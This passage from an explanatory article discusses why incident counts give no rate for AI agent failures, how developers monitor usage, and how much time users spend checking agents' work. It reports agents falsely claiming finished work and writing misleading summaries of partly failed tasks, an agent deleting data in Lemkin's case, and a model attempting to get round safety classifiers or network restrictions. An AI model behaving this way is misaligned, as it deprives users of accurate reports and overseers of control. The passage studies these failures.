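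Some of the missing checks would have been easier than others. A lawyer or consultant can open every reference, but Lemkin could not have anticipated the deletion by reading the agent's reports more carefully. He needed software that made the deletion impossible.

### Why incidents give no rate, and what people check

A count of reported incidents isn't enough to work out how often they happen, because the rate also depends on how many tasks agents carried out and how many incidents users missed. Suppose users report 200 false claims of finished work in a month. If agents carried out a million tasks and users noticed every false claim, the rate is 0.02%. If agents carried out 100,000 tasks and users noticed one false claim in 50, there were 10,000 false claims and the rate is 10%.

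People are also more likely to report some errors than others. An invented court case is easy to confirm and makes a good story, but a slightly wrong price in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed. If someone does notice it, they may blame the person who sent the spreadsheet rather than the model. The number of reports can rise because models got worse, more people use them, or more people have learned to check for errors.

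A developer that monitors usage can calculate how often a problem occurs. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored inside the company. A similar figure for false reports of finished work would be more useful to most users than any of the test scores above. It would be harder to produce, because a monitor would have to check each report against everything the agent did, whereas it can recognise an attempt to reach a blocked network from that action alone.

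How often people check agents' work matters just as much and is even less certain. Most people probably don't check everything, because checking is slow. The students who verified claims for Fan and colleagues needed about ten hours to check 120 claims, or five minutes each. At that rate, a report with 40 claims takes more than three hours to check, which may be longer than the user would have needed to write a shorter report.

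Better models also make users less likely to check summaries. With the older model, 27.6% of partly failed tasks came with a misleading summary, so a user who checked those tasks would find a hidden problem in about one of every four. With the newer model, the rate was 3.7%, or about one in 27, and many people would stop checking. Suppose a user carefully checked 90% of the older model's summaries but checks none of the newer model's. Summaries of partly failed tasks would have misled the user 2.8% of the time with the older model and would do so 3.7% of the time with the newer one, even though the newer model produces misleading summaries far less often.
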